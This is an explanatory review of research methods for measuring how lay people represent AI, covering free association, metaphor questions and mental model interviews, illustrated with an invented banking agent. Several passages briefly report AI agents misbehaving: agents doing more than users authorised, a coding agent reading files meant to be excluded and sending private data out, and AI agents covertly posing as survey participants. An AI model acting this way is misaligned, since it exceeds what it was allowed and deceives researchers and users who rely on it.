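# Comparing methods for measuring how lay people mentally represent advanced AI systems

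## What can be measured when people think about AI

Psychologists, political scientists, survey researchers and human-computer interaction researchers study lay people's ideas about artificial intelligence (AI). Lay people here are those without technical training in AI, though many now have some experience of it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 96% had heard or read at least a little about AI and that about half used chatbots. Researchers also ask about advanced AI systems, meaning highly capable general-purpose AI, existing or imagined. These include artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them.

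Studies of how people think about AI measure at least five different things, and a person's score on one is a poor predictor of their scores on the others. Journalists and policymakers quote the findings, often as if every study had measured the same thing, public opinion of AI.

### Five things a person can have in mind

Ines, an invented person, manages a small block of flats. Her bank offers her an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out actions on a person's behalf. The agent reads the building's invoices, finds tradespeople and pays them from the building's account.

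A person's mental representation of an AI agent consists of the features they give it, the category they put it in, and the words, images and feelings they associate with it. For example, when a researcher asks Ines what the agent is, she pictures a junior clerk inside her phone, puts it in the same category as her bank's telephone menu, and thinks of the words "helper", "robot" and "scam". *From tools to thieves*, a 2025 study of crowdsourced metaphors, found that real respondents gave similar images, comparing AI to a brain (10% of the metaphors), a robot (8%) and a genie (4%).

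Ines also has a mental model of the agent, meaning a representation of how it works that she uses to explain and predict its behaviour. She believes that it has a list of firms approved by the bank and can pay only those, so she expects a forged invoice to be rejected. Her model is wrong, because the agent will pay any account if the invoice looks right, but she relies on it and has therefore stopped checking invoices.

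Her attitude is her evaluation of the agent, which is negative. She does not trust it and wishes the bank had never brought it up.

Then the bank shows Ines two versions. One is free and pays bills under €200 without asking her. The other costs €6 a month and asks every time. She takes the free one. A preference is what a person would choose from a set of options. Hers can be consistent with her distrust, even though the two seem to clash, because the choice involved a price and a daily nuisance and the question about trust involved neither.

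Finally, suppose Ines spends a weekend reading briefing papers, discussing them in a small group and questioning a fraud investigator. She learns that forged invoices get through. By Sunday she thinks agents should pay known suppliers on their own but need a person's approval to pay a new one. This is her considered judgment, the view she holds after receiving information and discussing the question. She may feel as uneasy as before, and she may still picture the clerk in the phone first.

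Experiments with real people also show that some of these can change without others. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,702 participants, who read a description of an AI as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither. Reading about an autonomous AI made people see AI in general as more threatening but had no effect on the policies they wanted, so inferring a demand for regulation from the sense of threat would have been a mistake here. The paper describes the manipulation as "activating a mental model", but calling an AI autonomous or sentient tells people what it is more than how it works, so in the terms above it acts at least as much on their representation.

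### Where the terms come from

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik gave the first clear account of mental models in 1943. In a passage quoted in *Modeling learner-controlled mental model learning processes by a second-order adaptive network model*, he describes an organism that carries a "small-scale model" of the world in its head, which it can use to try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. Such a model need not look like what it represents. Craik's example, which Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2024) recount in *Reasoning about possibilities*, was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of cranks and geared shafts that predicts the tides but looks nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea.

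Philip Johnson-Laird later built a theory of reasoning on a similar idea. *Mental models and human reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, 2010) argues that people reason by picturing the possibilities that fit what they know, rather than by applying the rules of formal logic. They draw the conclusion that holds in those possibilities, and they prefer to work with one possibility rather than several. In one of Johnson-Laird's problems, Al and Ben are related by blood, and so are Ben and Cath. Many people conclude that Al and Cath are also related by blood, because they picture a single line of descent. But Al and Cath could be Ben's parents. People who reason about AI from one familiar case could make the same kind of mistake.

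Donald Norman applied the idea to machines in *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), which separates four things: the target system, t; an accurate conceptual model of it, C(t), which designers and teachers devise; the user's own mental model, M(t); and the scientist's conceptualization of that mental model, C(M(t)). In the invented case, t is the bank's agent, C(t) is the engineers' account of it, and M(t) is Ines's belief in a list of approved firms. A researcher's notes from talking to Ines are C(M(t)). Every study of lay thinking about AI likewise reports C(M(t)), not M(t) itself.

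The gap matters because people's mental models are untidy. Norman watched people solve arithmetic problems on hand-held calculators while thinking aloud. They pressed the CLEAR button several times, even on machines that did not need clearing, and some called the habit a superstition. They also mixed up the features of different calculators. Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable and have no firm boundaries. If Ines gives an interviewer a complete and consistent theory of the agent, some of it probably took shape during the interview.

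Since then the term has come into wider and looser use. *Mental models* (Jones, Ross and colleagues, 2011) defines mental models as personal, internal representations of external reality, which would cover both Ines's clerk and her list of approved firms. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviews 88 studies that elicit mental models of AI systems and finds two aims. Some researchers test how well people understand one particular system, while others look for lay theories about a whole class of systems. The review also finds that the old contrast between how a system behaves and how it works inside does not cover everything researchers record, because people also explain AI by analogy and by human traits.

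Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in their call for the workshop *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, add that authors use "mental model" interchangeably with related terms such as "folk theory", an everyday explanation of how a technology works, shared by people without technical training. They expect agents to make matters worse, since agents are opaque and act across a user's files and applications. For example, a programmer may list private files in .gitignore, a file that tells a version-control tool what to skip, and believe that a coding agent cannot read them. The agent may read them anyway, and the programmer may unknowingly send sensitive data to another company.

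A separate tradition studies the representations that groups share. In 1961 the social psychologist Serge Moscovici published a study of how the French public had taken up psychoanalysis, from which he developed the theory of social representations. These are the shared values, ideas and practices that let members of a community talk about a thing and find their way around it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Social Representations* (2014), their main function is to make the unfamiliar familiar, partly by fitting new things into existing categories.

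This tradition divides a social representation into three dimensions instead of five. *On Serge Moscovici's 95th anniversary* (Moliner, 2020) lists them as the information the representation contains, how that information is organised, and the attitude, which is how positive or negative the content is. Moscovici's scheme therefore includes attitude in the representation, while most survey researchers treat it as separate. The five-way division is a convention for keeping measurements apart and does not imply that the mind has five compartments.

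### What the word "AI" refers to

All five concern a referent, the particular thing a person thinks of on reading a word such as "AI", and the referent varies from one respondent to the next. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked Americans which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%. Another 8% named robots and science fiction, including *The Terminator*, 7% named images and videos, and 6% named generative AI and large language models. The categories large enough to publish add up to 61%, so about four in ten respondents gave a rarer answer or none.

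Earlier figures look different, partly because the question was different. In August 2023, the polling company YouGov had Americans pick from a list of ten technologies, and 20% chose robotic automation systems while 13% chose text-generation tools. Some shift from robots to chatbots is likely, but we cannot tell its size from the two polls because picking from a list and answering in one's own words are different tasks.

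Lay people also leave out of "AI" things that engineers would include. In *What Is Behind the Buzzword for Experts and Laymen*, Fortuna and Gorbaniuk (2022) asked 338 lay people and 173 IT professionals in Poland to rate 50 technologies from 1 to 7 as examples of AI. Both groups put the self-driving car first. Lay people ranked a police robot and a humanoid robot that makes pictures next, while professionals ranked facial recognition and neural networks next. Neural networks came 43rd among lay people. Product recommendation software came last among lay people, at 3.79, even though they rated their familiarity with it at 5.63 out of 7.

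Even when two people have the same product in mind, they may judge different effects of it. *What Do People Really Think About AI*, by the small research firm Second Raven, reports an October 2025 survey that asked 500 US adults whether AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. Half agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking about. Among those who had considered only effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had considered effects on society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. The firm concludes that what people had in mind entirely determined their answers. This goes too far, because the survey did not assign respondents to think about society, and a person who already dislikes AI may well mention job losses when an interviewer asks for reasons. Still, the overall figure of 50% combines two groups who were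 judging different effects.

Researchers can specify what they are asking about by describing it to participants. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) first gave participants short definitions of "AI agent" and "social intelligence" and showed them pictures of chatbots and robots. According to the paper, this means the answers are no longer entirely unprompted conceptions.

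The difficulty is greater for superintelligence because researchers cannot show respondents an example. To answer a question about it, people have to imagine one from what they know, perhaps a film or a much smarter version of a chatbot they used that morning. Two people may therefore both call superintelligence dangerous while picturing entirely different things. If researchers describe a superintelligence first, the answers are partly reactions to that description.

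### What makes a measurement valid

The referent problem threatens construct validity, which is how far an instrument measures what it is said to measure. A survey might ask how worried people are about "advanced AI", and its designers might treat the answers as a measure of fear that people will lose control of a superintelligence. Ines answers "very worried", with forged invoices in mind. Her answer is sincere and the survey records it correctly, but the designers mislabel it as fear of losing control. Surveying another 5,000 people would narrow the margin of error without correcting the label.

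External validity is how far a result holds for other people, settings and times. Pew Research Center drew its respondents from a panel that represents US adults, so its percentages apply to that population in February 2026. Fortuna and Gorbaniuk recruited volunteers through advertisements in internet groups. Their lay participants were 31 years old on average and gave their ratings in the spring of 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Even if their method captured well what those people counted as AI, the ranking could be out of date.

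Finding out which ideas exist is also a different task from finding out how common they are. Norman saw people clear a calculator when they didn't need to, which showed that the habit exists. His observations could not show what share of calculator users have it, and he gave no estimate. A poll with a fixed list can measure how common each listed idea is, but an idea left off the list cannot appear in the results under its own name. Open questions to a large sample, like the Pew item on what comes to mind, do some of both, but the answers are very short, and researchers learn almost nothing from "robots" about how the respondent thinks a robot works.

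### Five methods

In free association, people respond to a cue word or phrase with whatever comes to mind, and researchers use the responses to map how those people represent the subject. Gerakopoulou and Christakis (2025), in *A structural approach of the AI social representations*, had 249 Greek media students write three to five words for "Artificial Intelligence". The study placed technology and the future at the centre of the representation, and threats and uses at its edge, based on how often and how early each theme appeared. Metaphor questions, in which people complete a comparison such as "AI is like...", work in much the same way.

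In a mental model interview, a researcher starts with open questions about how a thing works and follows up on the person's answers. The researcher then produces a reconstruction of the person's mental model, C(M(t)) in Norman's notation, and can compare it with an expert account.

Attitude surveys ask a large sample fixed questions and report the percentage who give each answer. In Pew Research Center's 2026 survey, for instance, more adults expected AI to affect them negatively than positively. Some answers in any such survey are non-attitudes, which people with no prior view make up on the spot.

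In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options whose features the researchers vary at random, such as an agent's price, its spending limit and whether it asks first. The researchers use many such choices to calculate how much each feature raises or lowers an option's chance of being chosen. Ines made one such choice at her bank.

Deliberative Polling surveys a sample of people before and after they read briefings, discuss the subject in small groups and question experts. It measures their considered judgments and how far their views moved. These are the judgments of people who, unlike most of the public, have read about the subject and discussed it.

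## Free association and metaphor questions

Free association, in which people give the words that a cue brings to mind, is the simplest of the five methods. Francis Galton used it in the 19th century to study how experience shapes thinking and memory. Aeschbach, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *Mapping Mental Representations With Free Associations*, describe the modern procedure and provide software for it, the associatoR package for the programming language R. Researchers have to turn thousands of words into an account of what a group has in mind, and the choices they make in doing so affect that account.

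### Collecting and cleaning the words

The wording of a cue may prompt associations the researcher did not intend. For example, "agent" makes some people think of software and others of spies or estate agents.

Researchers also decide how many answers to request. Older studies usually collected one answer per cue. Small World of Words, a large online project with volunteer participants, collects up to three for each of more than 12,000 cues. Extra answers add variety, because many people start with the same few words. Aeschbach and colleagues point out that there is little evidence on the best number, and that some researchers ask for three simply because Small World of Words does. In a snowball design, people's own answers become new cues. *Social Representations of e-Mental Health* asked each person for three words related to "e-mental health" and then three more for each of those words,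 12 in total.

Researchers then clean the responses by unifying capitalization and spacing and correcting spelling, so that "Robot", "ROBOT" and "robto" count as one word. Aeschbach and colleagues recommend correcting by hand, because a single word gives an automatic spellchecker no context. They advise against reducing words to their stems, which can erase differences in meaning. Wulff and Mata (2022), in *On the semantic representation of risk*, collected up to 30 words from each of 1,205 German adults. They corrected 2.78% of the answers and deleted another 0.13%, such as "djjebdb" and "no idea". Deleting "no idea" does little harm when the cue is an everyday word like "risk", but if the cue were "superintelligence", the share of people who had no idea would be one of the more useful results.

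Some answers may come from AI agents rather than people. Raluca Rilla, a doctoral researcher in the Max Planck Society, showed in a master's thesis that AI agents can take part in online studies on their own and distort the distribution of answers. Their answers are hard to detect in free association tasks because a single word gives few clues about who or what wrote it.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher asks ten residents of Ines's building for the first three words they associate with "AI agent". After cleaning, the answers look like this:

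| Resident | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | helper | fast | chatbot |
| 2 | robot | film | jobs |
| 3 | chatbot | helper | fast |
| 4 | robot | jobs | scam |
| 5 | helper | chatbot | scam |
| 6 | spy | film | robot |
| 7 | chatbot | fast | helper |
| 8 | robot | jobs | film |
| 9 | helper | chatbot | scam |
| 10 | spy | scam | jobs |

A common way to analyse such lists comes from the study of social representations. Jean-Claude Abric argued that a social representation has a central core of its most widely shared and stable meanings, and a periphery of more numerous, more changeable meanings that differ from person to person. To look for the core, Pierre Vergès proposed in 1992 to record how many people give a word and how early they give it. Becerra, Mezzadra and colleagues (2025), in *Representaciones sociales de la inteligencia artificial*, explain that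 frequency alone is not enough to identify the central meanings, because a representation also has an organisation.

The residents gave 30 answers using eight different words, an average of 3.75 people per word, so words from four or more people count as frequent. The average position in the lists is 2, so words with a mean position below 2 count as early. These two cut-offs make four zones:

| Word | People | Mean position | Zone |
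|---|---|---|---|
| helper | 5 | 1.6 | core (frequent, early) |
| chatbot | 5 | 1.8 | core |
| robot | 4 | 1.5 | core |
| jobs | 4 | 2.5 | first periphery (frequent, late) |
| scam | 4 | 2.75 | first periphery |
| spy | 2 | 1.0 | contrast zone (rare, early) |
| fast | 3 | 2.33 | second periphery (rare, late) |
| film | 3 | 2.33 | second periphery |

Words in the contrast zone may come from a minority with a different representation. Here, two residents put "spy" first because they took "agent" to mean a secret agent.

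A small change in how the researcher cleans the responses can alter this result. Suppose residents 5 and 9 actually wrote "ChatGPT", and the researcher merged it with "chatbot". If the researcher had kept the two terms separate, only three people would have given "chatbot", and it would have dropped out of the core.

A more serious problem is that the table of zones can hide a split among respondents. In the invented building, "helper" and "robot" are both in the core, so someone who read only the table would think that the residents share an image of a helpful robot. Yet no resident gave both words, although about two would have done so by chance if the words were unrelated (5 × 4 / 10). Researchers can find such splits by drawing a network in which a link joins words that the same people gave. *Attitudes and perceptions of affected women towards endocrine endometriosis therapy* gave a pair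 of words a positive link if women mentioned them together more often than chance would predict, and a negative link if they did so less often. It then treated each densely linked group of words as a separate mental representation. Among these residents, "helper", "chatbot" and "fast" form one group and "robot", "film" and "jobs" form another.

Networks also involve cut-offs. *Free word association analysis of German laypeople's perception of biodiversity* kept only associations mentioned at least five times and hid the weakest links to make the diagram readable. This is reasonable for showing common ideas, but it removes the rare ones.

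In published studies of AI, the core is often too general to be very useful. Gerakopoulou and Christakis found that technology and the future were central for Greek students, and Becerra and colleagues found that "technology" was the most central word for Argentine students and graduates in 2024. *Making sense of social robots* (2016) reported a similar core of technology, help and future for 212 Portuguese adults given the cue "robot". If the core is nearly the same for "robot" and "artificial intelligence", it reveals little about how people picture either.

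### Measuring feeling

Researchers often want to know whether the associations are positive or negative. They can ask people to rate their own words, look the words up in a dictionary of emotional ratings, or classify them afterwards. A dictionary gives "robot" the same score every time, although resident 2 may be thinking of the machine that replaced him at work and resident 8 of a vacuum cleaner.

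Researchers can misjudge people's attitudes when they classify their words afterwards as positive, neutral or negative. Becerra and colleagues recount a Chilean survey in which Acevedo Caradeux and colleagues (2024) asked a representative sample of 1,117 people what first came to mind when they thought of AI. The researchers classified 49% of the answers as neutral, 36% as negative and 11% as positive. But when they asked directly whether AI was a threat or an opportunity in everyday life, 44% chose opportunity and 28% chose threat. One likely reason is that words such as "technology" and "future" counted as neutral, though many people who gave them may have meant them as praise. A person can also think first of unemployment and still expect AI to be useful to them.

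### Grouping by meaning: the study of "risk"

A network that links words given by the same person has little data to draw on when each person gives only three or five words. One person may write "scam" and another "fraud" without the two words ever appearing in the same list. Researchers therefore also group words by meaning. Some do this by hand. *Free word association analysis of students' perception of artificial intelligence* (2025), for example, sorted German pupils' answers into nine categories. Others use embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words with similar meanings have similar lists.

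An embedding can come from a language model, which handles any word but bases its meanings on other people's texts. It can also come from the second round of a snowball study, where participants' own associations to each word indicate what they mean by it. The second approach has little data on rare words. When Aeschbach and colleagues had GPT-4 imitate 1,000 participants to demonstrate their software, 26% of the words in the resulting data occurred three times or fewer. If each occurrence produces five further associations, each of these words has at most 15 associations to define it.

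Wulff and Mata introduced this snowball design in their study of "risk". In November 2016, each participant gave five associations to "risk" and then five to each of those. The researchers kept the 307 first-round words that had come up at least three times and compared them by their second-round associations, using a measure called weighted Jaccard similarity:

J(a, b) = Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ) / Σ max(aᵢ, bᵢ)

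Here aᵢ is the weight of association i for word a, such as the number of times people gave it. Suppose people associate "robot" with "metal" three times and "film" twice, and "android" with "metal" twice, "film" once and "phone" once. The smaller counts for each association add up to 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 and the larger ones to 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the similarity is 3/6 = 0.5.

An algorithm then sorted the 307 words into five groups, which the researchers named Threat, Fortune, Activity, Investment and Analysis. Threat words, such as "danger" and "fear", made up 54.5% of the answers people gave first but only 37.5% of all first-round answers. Fortune words, such as "money" and "fun", made up 30.4% of first-round answers and were the most common group among people's fourth and fifth answers. A study that collected only one answer per person would have found a more negative image of risk.

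The number of groups is partly a matter of convenience, because the words' meanings overlap. Wulff and Mata tested how stable the groups were by repeatedly resampling the second-round associations and regrouping the words. Three of the five groups were much more stable than the other two. For Threat and Fortune, 88% of the words stayed mostly with other words from their original group, as did 78% for Investment. The figures for Activity and Analysis were only 47% and 42%, and almost half of the Activity words ended up mostly with Threat words.

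Wulff and Mata also compared their map with earlier ones. In classic surveys, people rated activities and technologies, from smoking to nuclear energy, on scales that researchers had chosen, and the answers reduced to two main dimensions, dread and uncertainty. Wulff and Mata match these to their Threat and Analysis groups, though this is their own interpretation, and the same people did not complete both kinds of task. Their other three groups correspond loosely to the areas of life, such as finance and recreation, that later surveys of risk taking cover. They also compared the ten words closest to "risk" in a model built from large collections of text with the ten most frequent associations in Small World of Words. The two lists had little overlap. The text-based list was mostly about bad outcomes and uncertainty, while people also associated risk with positive things such as "reward",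 a favourable side that both older approaches had largely missed.

The groups were also similar in other languages. Wulff and Mata took Dutch and English associations from Small World of Words and calculated how similar the words were within and between the five groups. These patterns of similarity correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 across German, Dutch and English. How often people mentioned each group varied more, with Threat the most common in German and Dutch but Fortune the most common in English.

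People's associations only weakly predicted their answers to other questions. Participants also rated their willingness to take risks, in general and in six areas of life. The five groups explained on average about 2.5% of the differences between people in these ratings, and adding age and gender raised this to 4.8%. Aeschbach and colleagues report similarly weak to moderate links elsewhere, and recommend free association for comparing groups rather than individuals.

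Short word lists also leave out how people connect the ideas. Resident 4 may write "jobs" because she thinks AI agents will take people's jobs, and resident 8 because they do small jobs for him, but a word count treats the two answers as the same. Neither answer states a belief about causes. The order of the words does not measure commitment either. A person may write a word first because they are convinced of it or because it is a cliché, and the list does not show whether they would defend it or give it again next week.

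### Metaphors of AI

In metaphor questions, people complete the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___", giving a reason along with an image. In *From tools to thieves*, Myra Cheng and colleagues put this to 12,933 Americans on Prolific, a website for paid surveys, between May 2023 and August 2024. They asked "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" and told participants that there were no wrong answers.

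The researchers disabled copying and pasting to discourage participants from using AI. They also generated 100 answers with ChatGPT and removed 276 responses that closely resembled one of them, which left 11,790 valid answers. This filter would have missed AI-written answers unlike those 100, and may have removed some answers from people with ordinary ideas.

Software turned each answer into an embedding and sorted about 80% of the answers into 50 clusters. The researchers discussed these clusters and merged them into 20 groups, then added leftover answers that were close enough to one of the groups. About 10% of answers still belonged to no group. No single image of AI dominated. The most common groups were tool (10%), brain (10%) and search engine (9%), followed by assistant and robot (8% each) and computer (7%). Others included library, genie, child, friend and god.

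Cheng and colleagues then scored each answer for anthropomorphism, which means attributing human qualities to something that is not human. They used RoBERTa, a language model that estimates which word best fills a gap in a sentence. The model replaces "AI" with a gap, and the score compares the probabilities of human and non-human pronouns:

A = log [ (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) ]

For "AI is a teacher", the model might give "he" and "she" a combined probability of 0.12 and "it" a probability of 0.03. The ratio is 4, and the score is its logarithm, about 1.4. The study counts any score above zero as anthropomorphic and reports the percentage of answers that qualify.

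To measure warmth, the researchers used words that earlier research had linked to warmth or coldness. They averaged the embeddings of the warm words and subtracted the average of the cold ones, which gives a direction from cold to warm. An answer's warmth is the cosine similarity between its embedding and this direction, a number from −1 to 1. They measured competence in the same way. All 20 groups had positive average scores on both measures, except that "thief" was low in warmth.

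Over the period, the share of anthropomorphic answers rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. People became more likely to compare AI to a teacher, friend or assistant and less likely to compare it to a computer or search engine.

The answers also predicted trust. After the metaphor question, participants rated whether AI would be accurate, good for most people and safe. Demographics, the date and how much people used AI explained 12% of the differences in trust. The 20 metaphor groups explained another 3 percentage points, and the three scores a further 6. Warmth and competence were the strongest predictors apart from AI use, and comparing AI to a thief predicted low trust.

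This link does not show that friendlier images cause people to trust AI. Everyone answered the metaphor question first, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have influenced later answers. The two measurements also overlap. A person who writes that AI is like a fairy godmother "there to help you" has already expressed a favourable attitude, so she is likely to agree later that AI will have a positive effect on most people.

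### How far the metaphor findings hold

The question was about how AI works, but not all the answers explain this. "AI works like training a dog how to do tricks" expresses a mental model, since the participant goes on to explain that it learns from rewards. "It grinds my gears" expresses an attitude, and many other answers, such as "a floating brain", are images with little explanation. Cheng and colleagues say that the metaphors reflect mental models, but most of their analysis reduces each metaphor to a group label and three scores. Participants state their beliefs about the mechanism after the word "because", but the analysis does not examine these beliefs separately.

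Automatic scoring can also misclassify answers. One participant compared AI to "a genius friend" without "a high emotional capacity". The pronoun test would probably count this as anthropomorphic because friends are people, even though the participant is distinguishing AI from people. The score measures how human the comparison is, which can differ from how human the participant thinks AI is. Grouping also produces errors. For example, an answer comparing AI to a substitute teacher was grouped with comparisons to computers. Human ratings of a few hundred of the same answers would show how often these errors occur.

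The trend over time is based on few data points. Warmth had a correlation of 0.62 with time across 12 monthly averages, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.88 if we treat the months as independent. The rise in anthropomorphism is better supported, with a correlation of 0.80 and an interval from about 0.42 to 0.94. The number of months is also unclear. The paper reports 12 and says that technical problems prevented data collection in July 2023, but its breakdown of participants lists 13 monthly samples, including 846 people for July, and these add up exactly to the final sample of 12,903.

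Each sample also consisted of different people. The share of white participants fell from 74% in May 2023 to 56% in February 2024, then rose to 63% in August 2024. Participants of colour gave more anthropomorphic answers on average, so the change in samples could explain part of the rise, though probably only a small part. If participants of colour gave such answers 10 percentage points more often than white participants, the 11-point increase in their share between May 2023 and August 2024 would raise the overall figure by only about 1 point. By comparison, a 34% rise from a starting level of, say, 30% would be about 10 points.

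Cheng and colleagues describe the sample as nationally representative, based on a check with weighting software. But people aged 65 or over make up more than a fifth of US adults and never made up more than 2.7% of a monthly sample. The September 2023 sample included about four of them. The findings best describe younger, highly educated Americans who take online surveys.

Becerra and colleagues found an apparently opposite trend in Argentina. They collected word associations from students and graduates in 2021 and 2024, and the dominant idea changed from "robot" to "technology", which they interpret as a move from a human-like image of AI to a more practical one. Both findings may be correct, because the countries, dates, samples and questions differ. "Technology" is a natural word association, but hardly anyone would say that AI is like technology. A metaphor question prompts people to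 compare AI with something else, often a person or an animal, so it probably produces more human-like answers than free association does.

### From "AI" to advanced AI

The cue in these studies was "AI" or "artificial intelligence", but some participants brought up more advanced systems. One participant in *From tools to thieves* called AI the biggest threat to our existence apart from nuclear weapons, because people underestimate "how powerful Godlike intelligence really is". The paper put this answer in its "god" group, along with "AI is like a God because It knows everything". In the statistical analysis, membership of that group predicted higher trust, so someone studying fears of superintelligence would not find this answer in a group associated with distrust.

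The cue "AI agent" does not solve the problem. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, participants first received a definition, and 89% then said they had interacted with an AI agent they considered socially intelligent. Of these, 97.2% said it was a chatbot and 2.8% a physical robot. The question favoured chatbots by asking about agents people had already met, so the result does not show what they would imagine if asked about agents in general. But it suggests that many people use the word "agent" for something that mainly talks, while developers use it for systems that act.

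No published free-association study seems to have used "AGI" or "superintelligence" as the cue. Such a study could randomly assign each participant "AI", "AI agent" or "superintelligence". If the three lists of associations were nearly identical, that would suggest people do not distinguish between the terms. A second round of associations would help separate people who know the term from those who respond to only part of it, for example by writing "Superman". The researchers would also need to record who had never heard the term and ask what each person had been picturing.

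The German Socio-Economic Panel (SOEP), a long-running survey that returns to the same households, will provide larger data on AI in general through its 2026 module, *AI – Free Association Test*. The module's researchers include Rilla and Anne-Marie Nussberger of the Max Planck Society. Because the panel also covers its members' attitudes and circumstances, researchers should be able to test whether a person's associations with AI predict their other answers any better than associations with "risk" did. SOEP expects to release the data around April 2029.

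## Mental model interviews

If a resident writes "helper" and "scam" next to "AI agent", an interviewer can ask how the agent helps and how a scam would get past it. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) describe the best-known procedure for such interviews in *Our Mental Models Approach*. They developed it for communicating about risks. They complain that people who write warnings usually ask technical experts what the public should hear and then pass the draft around a committee. The writers don't learn what their readers already believe or whether they understand the warning, and when the warning fails, the writers may conclude that the public is stupid.

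In the mental models approach, researchers diagram what experts know, interview members of the public, and compare the interviews with the diagram. They then use a questionnaire to measure how common the beliefs they found are, and write and test a message. Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff report in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023) that researchers have applied the approach to dozens of subjects, including radon, vaccines, flooding and breast cancer.

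### Drawing the expert diagram

Researchers begin with a decision that the intended audience faces. They ask members of that audience what they want and what their options are, then ask specialists what they know that bears on the choice. Ines, for example, has to decide whether to let the bank's agent into the building's account and which payments it should check with her first.

The researchers arrange what they learn in an influence diagram, in which an arrow from one factor to another means that knowing the first should change one's prediction of the second. A small invented diagram for Ines's agent might look like this in words:

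- false account number on an invoice → payment to the wrong account → money lost
- spending limit and approval rule → payment to the wrong account
- hours before someone notices → share of the money recovered → money lost
- documents the agent can open → private data sent to another company

If Ines knows that the agent must ask before it pays a new account, for instance, she should expect it to pay fewer forgers.

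Research on real agents helps to check such a diagram. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, distinguishes tasks by privacy, how much an error would matter and whether the user can undo the action. The invented diagram covers all three. But the students' dissatisfaction, which the paper calls "delegation regret", came from the agent doing more than they would have authorised, not from its errors. A diagram that deals only with lost money would leave out this regret, so the researchers should add a factor for the difference between what Ines thinks she has allowed and what the agent may actually do.

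Researchers can build the expert model by interviewing specialists or by reviewing published work, as *A qualitative study of the knowledge, attitudes, and behaviors* did for workers exposed to diesel exhaust in British Columbia. Diesel exhaust changes slowly, but a company can change an AI agent overnight, so a review of papers may describe a version that is no longer in use. The engineers who know the current version, meanwhile, work for the company that sells it.

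### Holding the interview

Researchers need a nearly complete diagram before they design the interview, because it determines which topics they cover. But the interviewer should not show it to participants. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues write in *Mental Models Interviews* (2001) that the goal is to get people to talk as much as possible while imposing as little as possible of other people's ideas and terminology.

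Interviewers resolve this tension by moving from general to specific prompts. The interviewer might begin by asking Ines to describe what happens when an AI agent looks after a bank account. She says that it knows which firms it can pay. Repeating her wording, the interviewer asks how it knows, and she explains her theory of an approved list. The interviewer waits until she has run out of things to say before raising topics from the diagram that she has not mentioned, such as what happens after a mistaken payment. A question about false account numbers comes last, because she would learn from it that such numbers can fool an agent.

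A mental model interview can open with free association. In *Investing in a good pair of wellies*, a study of how non-experts understand climate terminology, interviewers asked for the three words or phrases that came to mind for "climate change adaptation" and then explored the answers. The paper notes that survey questions inevitably supply some information through their wording.

Some researchers disclose information on purpose. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), 22 people used a chatbot for a month, and interviewers then gradually showed them the hidden instructions its developers had given it. This is a good way to study how people revise their ideas, but researchers who want participants' original mental models have to elicit them before the first disclosure.

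Even with a careful interviewer, Ines may form part of her theory during the interview, and an answer she invents on the spot cannot explain why she stopped checking invoices a month earlier. Interviewers should therefore accept "I've never thought about it" as a finding rather than press for a theory.

### Comparing, counting and testing

Researchers then code the transcripts, labelling each passage with the idea it expresses. In *Differences in comprehending and acting on pandemic health risk information*, the expert model came from the web pages of the Norwegian Institute of Public Health. One researcher first applied codes taken from that model, then made new codes for anything it did not cover, and the team discussed the result. Without the new codes, the researchers could have found only errors and omissions by the public.

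In Ines's building, the comparison could produce results like these:

| What an interviewee says | Compared with the diagram | What the researchers do |
|---|---|---|
| "It can only pay firms the bank has approved" | Wrong | Correct it in the message |
| Nothing about false account numbers, even when prompted | Missing | Explain the risk |
| "If it pays the wrong firm, I just cancel the payment" | True only for a short time | Say how long she has |
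| "The owners would blame me, and not the bank" | Not in the diagram | Add responsibility to the diagram |

Studies have found both kinds of gap. In the Issues in Science and Technology article, Kara Morgan and Fischhoff describe interviews about radon, a radioactive gas that can collect in houses. People assumed that it was a lasting contaminant, like toxic waste, but householders can deal with it readily. In Kenya, researchers looking into why farmers rejected a disinfectant dip for poultry carcasses found that consumers did not want dipped chicken because they were afraid of the chemical, which the experts had not known.

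Interviews show which beliefs exist, and a structured questionnaire then estimates how common they are. *The Pesticide Risk Beliefs Inventory* is one such questionnaire, built on the mental models approach. Suppose 4 of 20 interviewees believe in the approved list, and 310 of 1,000 bank customers then tick "true" for "The agent can pay only firms that the bank has approved". The questionnaire gives a much more precise figure, but it measures agreement with a statement, which is slightly different from already holding the belief. Some customers who had never thought about a list will agree because the statement sounds sensible, so the 31% may include many who would never have acted on the belief.

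Finally, the researchers draft a message and ask people from the intended audience to think aloud as they read it. Suppose the draft reads: "The agent may pay a forged invoice. Check new suppliers yourself." A test reader says, "So the ones we've always used are fine." This is wrong because a forger can send an invoice in the name of the building's usual plumber with a different account number. Ines made the same mistake when she concluded, after her weekend of discussion, that agents could pay known suppliers without approval. The researchers change the message to "Check every new account number yourself" and test it again.

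### How many interviews are enough

If a share p of the population holds a belief and researchers interview n people at random, the chance that nobody in the sample holds it is (1−p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one person does is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a belief held by one person in ten, 20 interviews give 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The same formula gives the other figures in this table:

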